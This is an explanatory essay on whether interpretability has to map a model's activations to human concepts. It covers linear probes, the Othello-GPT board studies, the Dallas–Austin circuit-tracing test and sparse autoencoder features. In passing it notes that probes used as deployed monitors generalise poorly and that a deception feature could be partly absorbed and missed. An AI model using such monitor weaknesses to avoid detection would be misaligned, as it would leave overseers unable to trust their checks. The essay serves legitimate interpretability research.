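# Must interpretability map a model's activations to human concepts?

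## What it means to map an activation to a concept

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. Engineers choose the training procedure that sets the weights, but they do not write the steps that the finished network follows. Anyone with access to a network can print every number it computes between input and output, but the numbers have no labels. Most interpretability research therefore ends in some kind of translation, such as matching one pattern to Texas and another to the past tense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, calls the field's methods largely human-centric because they aim at an understanding that a person can interpret and reason about.

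### From a list of numbers to "concept present"

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, for each token position, it computes a list of numbers. That list is an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Within a layer, an attention module moves information between positions, and an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer *n* is

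*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

where *h*₀ is the vector for the input token. Later layers get all their information from this sum.

Early work tried to interpret single entries of an activation, or neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly study directions in the space of possible activations. How far an activation extends along a direction can indicate how strongly the model represents something.

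A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose an activation has only three entries, *h* = (2, 0.5, −1), and suppose the direction *d* = (0.8, 0, −0.6) goes with talk of bridges. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

*h* · *d* = (2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0) + (−1 × −0.6) = 2.2

Since *d* has length 1, the activation extends 2.2 units along the direction. Someone might pick a threshold of 1.5 because it separates passages about bridges from other passages in a set of labeled examples. The score of 2.2 is above the threshold, so the activation is labeled "bridge present". A different activation, (0.5, 3, 1), scores −0.2 and is labeled "absent". Adding 2*d* to the second activation gives (2.1, 3, −0.2), which scores 1.8 and crosses the threshold. Researchers call this addition steering, and the question is whether it makes the model start writing about bridges.

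The word "bridge" came from whoever labeled the examples, not from the calculation. The score also loses a lot of information. The activation (2.75, 0, 0) scores 2.2 too, as does every other point on a plane of activations. In a real model, one score reduces thousands of numbers to a single number.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts lie along directions in a model's activation space. In its strong form, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions and nothing else. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) presents this view as common to several popular methods. Barez and colleagues find better support for a weaker version, in which only some concepts have directions. They list counterexamples, including features that interact nonlinearly and features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis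 as a useful approximation. They also warn against reading too much into a direction that works. For example, a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests may be one of several structures that represent refusal.

Interpretability researchers use "feature" in two senses, which causes confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post, collects passages in which the word means something inside the network and, a few lines later, something in the picture that the network responds to. Philosophers of mind call the first the vehicle and the second the content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. "Feature" is most useful as a word for the vehicle, meaning a unit of the model's representation, usually a direction, whether or not people have a word for it.

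Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description. A human concept is narrower, a category that people already have and can apply. It is not yet known how much the two differ in practice, and the survey describes research on concepts without a human counterpart as underexplored. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people will have to coin new words.

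### How a label gets attached, and what it is for

Sometimes researchers choose the label first. To find out whether a model represents the past tense, for example, they collect sentences, mark each one as past or not, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mark from the activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out two limits of this method. Probing can find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label data for. A successful probe also establishes only a correlation, so the model may never use the information that the activations carry.

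Other researchers find a component first and name it afterward. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into a few unnamed directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or a language model then reads the passages on which a direction is most active and writes down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, observe that nothing in the training requires the directions to be readable. The naming step is also easy to get wrong, because people can find plausible labels even for directions picked arbitrarily. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the example passages came from.

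Researchers can also describe an activation in free text or mathematics instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. A natural language autoencoder uses one language model to turn an activation into a few English phrases and a second to turn the phrases back into an activation. Mathematical descriptions have worked for small networks. Sharkey and colleagues recount that one small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock) by using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, and they would have found nothing if they had looked for the digit carrying taught in school.

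These mappings get credit for three different jobs, which roughly match the steps of decomposition, description and validation that Sharkey and colleagues set out for reverse engineering. The first is finding structure, which means breaking the numbers into parts that recur and make a difference. The second is explaining that structure to a person. The third is checking that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the state does and not merely something correlated with it. Explaining the structure requires terms the person can grasp, but finding it does not seem to, since a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without them. It is less clear whether checking does, because a check needs a prediction that could fail, and predictions can come in words or in numbers.

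### The Dallas test

Researchers usually check an explanation with an intervention, in which they change an activation and observe whether the model's output changes as the explanation predicts. In the standard illustration, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized something close to the whole sentence.

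To find out, they built a substitute model that is easier to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how it replaces the MLPs with features, using 30 million for Haiku. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Training keeps the number of active features small. For the Dallas sentence, the researchers traced which features increased the activation of which others, and sorted features with related meanings by hand into groups labeled "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The resulting graph contained both the two-step route and a shortcut.

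So far this was a hypothesis about the substitute. After settling their labels and groups, the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by suppressing the groups one at a time. When they suppressed "Dallas", activity in "Texas" fell, "say a capital" barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something that was not a capital. The researchers then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" one, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps required stronger changes to the groups' activity, particularly when the replacement was not a U.S. state.

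This is good evidence for the label "Texas", because the label implied something about the output and Haiku could have gone on answering "Austin". But the swap does not single out one label, since a group of features that meant "the place governed from Austin" would also have passed. Only the other passages on which the features are active can narrow the meaning down. Part of the prediction also requires no geography. Someone who knew only that one group plays the same role in the Oakland sentence as another plays in the Dallas sentence could have predicted that swapping them would produce the Oakland answer. The names helped the researchers choose what to swap, and they help everyone else understand the result, but it is less clear that the check itself depended on them.

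The larger reservation is that the features came from the substitute. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest substitute for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, and its top prediction for the next token matched the model's on half of them. When they study a single prompt, they add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly. They acknowledge that the substitute may still reach those outputs by a different mechanism. It also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas prompt is one of these. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the problem shrinks but does not disappear, because the features belong to the substitute while the answer "Sacramento" came from the real model. That seems right, since a badly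 wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that Haiku then fails to produce.

### Concepts, propositions and words

What exactly did the experiment find? Three descriptions are easy to run together.

A state is conceptual if it involves a category that applies across cases, as "Texas" applies in a question about capitals and in one about oil. It is propositional if its content can be true or false. The proposition that Dallas is in Texas meets this condition, but "Texas" on its own does not. A state is linguistic if it consists of words in some language. The English sentence "Dallas is in Texas" and the German sentence "Dallas liegt in Texas" express the same proposition, while a shopping list consists of words but states no proposition.

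The Dallas swap supports the claim that, in this computation, Haiku has an internal state that works much as the concept of Texas would. Saying that Haiku believes that Dallas is in Texas is a stronger claim, because it attributes a propositional attitude, a state such as belief or desire that is directed at a proposition. An active "Texas" feature does not establish that Haiku has such a state. The experiment also does not suggest that the intermediate step consists of English words, since the label is in English only because the researchers write in English.

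Similar distinctions apply to knowledge, of which philosophers commonly recognize three kinds.

To know that something is the case is to know a proposition. For example, a traveler who knows that the last train leaves at eleven can write this down for a friend, who then knows it too.

Knowing how is an ability, such as being able to ride a bicycle. A good cyclist turns the handlebars toward the side on which she is falling, usually without being able to say so, and someone who has only read about it will probably still fall off. Some philosophers dispute the division between knowing how and knowing that. They argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of doing it is a way to ride.

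Acquaintance is direct awareness of a thing, like knowing the taste of pineapple. Someone who has read everything about pineapples but never eaten one seems to lack something that a single bite would supply. Philosophers disagree about whether acquaintance is knowledge and whether it requires concepts.

Interpretability raises two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether researchers must map a model's activations to human concepts to understand or check the model. The second is whether a system could have non-propositional knowledge of its own states, which is knowledge that does not consist in holding a proposition true. The usual candidates for this kind of knowledge are know-how and acquaintance.

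The first question is about observers and their methods, and its answer may depend on the job, since finding structure, telling a person about it and checking an account have different requirements. The second is about the system's access to itself. Answering one doesn't answer the other. A physicist can know the equations that keep a bicycle upright without being able to ride one, and a child can ride without knowing the equations. Engineers might have a complete mathematical account of a network that has no knowledge of itself. A system might also track its own states and act on them skillfully in a form that neither it nor anyone else could put into words. That skill would be of limited use to an inspector, who needs evidence that an outsider can examine.

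## Reading a game board from Othello-GPT with probes

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc placed on the tenth move may have changed color several times by the thirtieth, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current color of each disc.

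In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to study whether a network trained only on sequences learns to represent the process that produced them. They trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They encoded each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and gave the network neither the rules nor a board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The network had not simply memorized games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a copy trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which excluded a quarter of all possible games.

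### Training a probe to find the board

To look for the board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained probes. A linear probe for one tile takes an activation *x*, here a list of 512 numbers, and computes three scores, for "black", "white" and "empty". Each score is a dot product with its own direction, as in the bridge example. With the three directions stacked in a matrix *W*, the probe's output is

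*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so this probe would answer "black".

The directions in *W* start out arbitrary. Researchers replay many games, record the activation after each move and use an ordinary program to work out the true board. They then adjust *W* in small steps so that the correct answer gets a higher probability, leaving Othello-GPT's own weights alone, and test the result on positions they held back. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate step,

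*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets the probe respond to combinations that no single weighted sum can capture.

The linear probes got at least 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, while nonlinear probes on the untrained network got about 25% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a form that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

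They then checked whether the network uses this information. In each of 1,000 positions, they picked a tile, such as one with a white disc, and changed the activations step by step until the probe classified the tile as black. They let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On a separate set of 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This second result is more impressive because the training games contained no such boards.

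### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, a linear probe was enough to read the board from the same trained network.

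| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

The reason is that a disc's color depends on both whether it belongs to the player to move ("mine") and whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. If the network has one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe for "black" can only add weighted contributions from the two, so any weight on "mine" helps on Black's turns and hurts on White's. A nonlinear probe can treat the two kinds of turn differently. The earlier probes presumably got their error down to 1.7% this way, by converting "mine" into black or white themselves.

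The new labels also suit the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labeled "mine" or "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes this point and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. In the larger network, Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's.

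The intervention became simpler too. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile to the residual stream at each layer turned the opponent's disc there into the current player's. The network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the edited board, about as few as with the earlier step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors on average.

The network was the same in both studies, but the labels were different. Its activations looked nonlinear when labeled with black and white, while a dot product was enough to read them with the other pair of labels. Any Othello player uses both pairs, so the difficulty did not come from a concept that people lack. Li and colleagues were right that black and white are not linear in these activations, and Nanda and colleagues present their result as an addition to that finding, not a refutation. Whether a representation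 is linear depends on both the network and the choice of labels.

Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example. Suppose a model computes the gravitational force between two objects, and researchers find a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. They could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

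Finding the right labels took human insight, and an automatic search might not have done as well. Sparse autoencoders find only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT, according to the title of a research report cited in *From States to Dynamics* (2026).

Even with the right labels, the board does not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move, the network often finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes get the whole board right. This happens even when the probes only have to get the tiles that make each move legal right. Editing the board still works in late positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several circuits run in parallel and that some can find legal moves without a full board.

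### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task instead of only reading an answer from the activations. For example, a language model's activations usually preserve the input word, so a flexible enough probe could memorize which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they made up a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Cat" might get the tag for verbs in every sentence. Since these tags have nothing to do with English grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorizing them word by word. The measure is

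selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. An MLP probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but it also scored 92.8% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

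*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this measure's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The paper's prompting-based method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

In Othello-GPT, the untrained network serves a similar purpose to a control task. The nonlinear probe failed on that network, so it cannot work out the board from just any encoding of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still cautions that the nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board. The linear probe's success removes most of this worry, because a weighted sum has very little capacity to replay a game with all its captures.

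Selectivity does not reveal when a probe detects a real feature other than the one it is labelled with. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a set of pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. A probe for "basketball" trained on them may detect orange instead. Similarly, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early probes for true statements failed on negated sentences, which suggests that they tracked something that happened to correlate with truth in the training examples.

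Some researchers now design controls for a particular correlate of the property they are probing for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's chain of reasoning will work when copied into another computation. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes score higher than this control.

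Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reads each score against two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs alone predict the target, and the ceiling is how well everything the network receives predicts it. The useful number is how far the probe gets from one to the other:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies. When the kind of data changed, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data was less informative. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe recovered 78% of the range between them before the change and 82% after it. Garg also revisited four influential probing studies, on geography, Othello boards, truth and the demographics of users. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the input text, but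 the text largely explained others. In Nanda and colleagues' figures, guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, so the black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy is about 13 percentage points above that simple baseline.

### Decoding a concept and having it

Interventions on Othello-GPT's board representation changed its predicted moves as expected, but similar tests have failed on other networks. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between the board that a probe reads and the moves that its game-playing models predict. Choosing move sequences to disrupt the probe's reading was a poor way to make the models predict illegal moves. The probe also matched the true board more closely than the models' own predictions did, which makes sense only if the models were not fully using the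 board information that the probe read.

A probe can decode information that a model doesn't use, and it can miss information that the model does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from those positions, but replacing the activations no longer changed the answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a truth probe down into features and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behavior. Sharkey and colleagues advise using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then confirm by other means.

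Even a selective probe and a successful intervention leave open whether the network has the concept. Freiesleben sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part has to be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing it has to change the concept's role in the prediction. A probe tests only the first condition. He mainly disputes the claim that single neurons store human concepts, which he thinks rests on weak evidence and confirmation bias. The "mine" and "yours" directions are not single neurons, but they do well on both conditions.

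A successful intervention can fit more than one meaning, as with the label "Texas" in the Dallas test. Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that labeled examples also leave the meaning open, because they show only which cases a concept covers. An image network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. If the right concept is missing from a fixed list, researchers may also pick the closest one available, much as the first Othello probes could label pieces only as black or white.

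"Mine" has the same problem. It could equally mean "a disc that can close a trap this turn", since ownership affects legal moves in no other way. Human players want to own more discs than their opponent, but Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its "mine" need not be connected to that goal. Räz counts such connections as part of a concept's meaning and suggests combining independent methods to narrow the meaning down. The difference between the two readings doesn't affect predictions of legal moves, but it would matter to someone who wanted to conclude that the network understands the game.

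### Probes on new data

The Othello result has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal states to the board without supervision. But Othello has fixed rules, so a program can label every position correctly. Probes for less clearly defined concepts have to work on text unlike their training data, and they have had mixed success.

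*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) finds that probes for grammatical sentences also work on new datasets and on kinds of error they were not trained on. They are still more accurate on familiar kinds, by an average of 14.0% or 6.64% depending on which part of the sentence the researchers probe. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that estimate how well someone writes in a language lost 37.9% of their performance on unfamiliar collections of texts. They seem to have learned to recognize the language and the topic instead. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which a deployed monitor would have to handle.

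The choice between linear and nonlinear probes also remains open. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains probes to predict, before a model starts writing, whether it will get a problem right. For one model set to reason at length, an MLP probe scored 0.76 and a linear probe 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper suggests that reasoning leaves the signal in a nonlinear form. Given the Othello-GPT result, the signal could also be linear under a label that nobody has tried.

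## Naming the features a sparse autoencoder finds

The first Othello-GPT probes used labels that didn't suit the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem by learning its dictionary of directions before anyone names them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They found features for famous people, countries, bugs in code and the Golden Gate Bridge.

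### Fitting many features into few dimensions

Sparse autoencoders rely on the linear representation hypothesis and the superposition hypothesis. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions.

A small example shows how this could work. An activation with two entries has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three unit-length directions can point 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. Each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the activation. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative scores with zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active with strength 1, each scores 0.5 and the third scores −1, so the signs are still right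 but the strengths are too low. If all three are active with strength 1, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0).

Superposition works only if few features are active at once. An activation vector with thousands of entries has room for far more directions, and they interfere with each other less. Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, since each neuron would take part in many features.

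### What the training rewards

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes how active each feature *i* is:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

This is a dot product with a direction *e*ᵢ, as in a linear probe, plus a constant *b*ᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up a second set of directions, each weighted by how active its feature is:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

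where *c* is a constant vector and *n* is the number of features. Training adjusts the directions and constants to reduce

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + … + *f*ₙ‖*d*ₙ‖)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the copy. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Multiplying by the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ closes a loophole. Without it, the SAE could make every *f* smaller and every *d* longer, which would lower the penalty without changing the copy.

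Neither term in the autoencoder's loss depends on whether a person can understand the features. Templeton and colleagues call the loss a proxy for interpretability. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, their proxy measures improved, but the features became harder to interpret for reasons they couldn't identify.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three dictionaries trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature counts as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

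| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions left out up to 35% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries also lacked features for some concepts the model knew. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimate that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion live features, and their largest had about 12 million. They think they may be orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that completing it with current methods would take more computing power than training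 Sonnet did.

As the last column of the table shows, the single "San Francisco" feature in the small dictionary splits into eleven more specific features in the large one. This raises a different problem, because we can't tell from the loss which level of detail Sonnet itself uses.

### From example texts to a bridge

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the 34M dictionary, where it was at first identified only by a number. To name it, Templeton and colleagues collected the passages on which it was most active. In one, a traveler hurries to see the bridge before sunset, and in another, someone compares a different bridge to it because of the color. Essentially all of these passages mention the bridge.

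They then had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label fitted about 1,000 activations of the feature, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations got high grades, but weak ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. That could mean the dictionary is imperfect, the label is slightly off, or Sonnet itself uses weak activity for related ideas.

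This test starts from texts on which the feature is active, so it can't measure how often the feature stays off when the bridge is mentioned. The researchers found that harder to measure and made only a basic check. They gave Sonnet the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation in every example. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE on text alone.

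"Scaling Monosemanticity" also steered Sonnet by fixing the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" at ten times its highest normal activity. Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good support for the label because it is a separate kind of evidence. The label came from passages where the feature was active, while the steering worked in conversations where it had been inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside Sonnet's normal range, so the result is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

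Another feature shows how such tests can correct a label. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program, but "Python typo" would have been too narrow a label, because the feature was also active on typos in C and Scheme. It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it was active on division by zero in a program. The researchers therefore labeled it as a feature for errors in code. When they fixed it at three times its maximum activation, Sonnet made up an error message for a correct program. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value, Sonnet predicted the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

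### Scoring a label by its predictions

Nobody can examine millions of features this closely by hand. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) had automated the work for neurons, and other researchers later applied the same procedure to SAE features. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activity and writes a short explanation of it. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activity on other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, with 1 being perfect.

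Most of the labels for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, got low scores. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the roughly 0.6% that scored at least 0.8. They sampled 300 of these labels, had GPT-3.5 write examples that fitted each one, and searched a large body of text for other words on which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among the 300 labels, those with higher scores were not more accurate.

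This can happen because of how labels are scored. GPT-4 made its predictions on ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but random passages rarely contain "2001", so the mistake almost never lowers the score.

Testing more passages would fix that, but it wouldn't help when two labels predict the same activity. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. Both labels fit every passage, so only the neuron's effect on later computation could show which is right. Huang and colleagues tested such effects by copying neurons' values from one prompt to another, and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels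 implied.

These results are about neurons, and SAE features score better. When Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, Opus predicted the features' activity significantly more accurately from explanations it had written. But the score still measures only how well an explanation predicts activity, so a high score can't show that a label names what a feature does rather than something correlated with it.

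### Training the dictionary again

If an SAE finds the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions, and also their decoder directions, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

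By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had convincing labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated.

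Overlap depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose got these figures with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. SAEs with the kind of penalty Anthropic used were more stable, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features shared. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's are very large, so none of these percentages applies directly to Sonnet.

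Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what kind of features fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, with dictionaries half the size of the Pythia ones, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features contributed most to the SAEs' copies of the activations and to the model's predictions. Removing unstable features barely affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The labels of unstable features mentioned parts of words 38.9% of the time, against 11.3% for stable ones.

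The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space, so they are not just noise. Two surveyors could map the same field with differently rotated axes and agree about every location, although neither set of axes belongs to the field. The result weakens the case for reading a single feature as a unit of the model, but the SAE may still have found something real at a coarser level. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space.

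A network with random weights is a stricter test, because it has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that in many settings, SAEs trained on randomly initialized Pythia networks got labeling scores and reconstruction quality similar to those for trained networks. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations. An SAE can therefore find a direction for a particular word, and the label for that direction will be accurate even though it describes nothing the network has learned. The paper recommends measuring how abstract the features are and routinely using random networks as a comparison, much as the Othello researchers did for their probes. The Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to do well by this standard, since nothing about random weights would lead a network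 to use one direction for the bridge's Chinese name, its Greek name and a photograph.

### How the penalty can distort a feature

The sparsity penalty sometimes favors a misleading feature. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from earlier work, an SAE has a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may then stay off on "lion", even though the word starts with L. Researchers call this feature absorption.

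This follows from the loss. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with L and one for lions. Two separate features would each need an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum would rebuild the activation just as well with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. So training favors a "lion" feature that includes the L direction, and the "starts with L" feature remains for words like "lamp".

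Someone who relied on the general feature to detect words starting with L would miss some of them without warning. The same could happen with a deception feature that more specific features had partly absorbed. It is unclear how common absorption is. Paulo and Belrose found none in their own SAEs, but they note that the available measure was not designed for the layers they studied.

### Features of the activations

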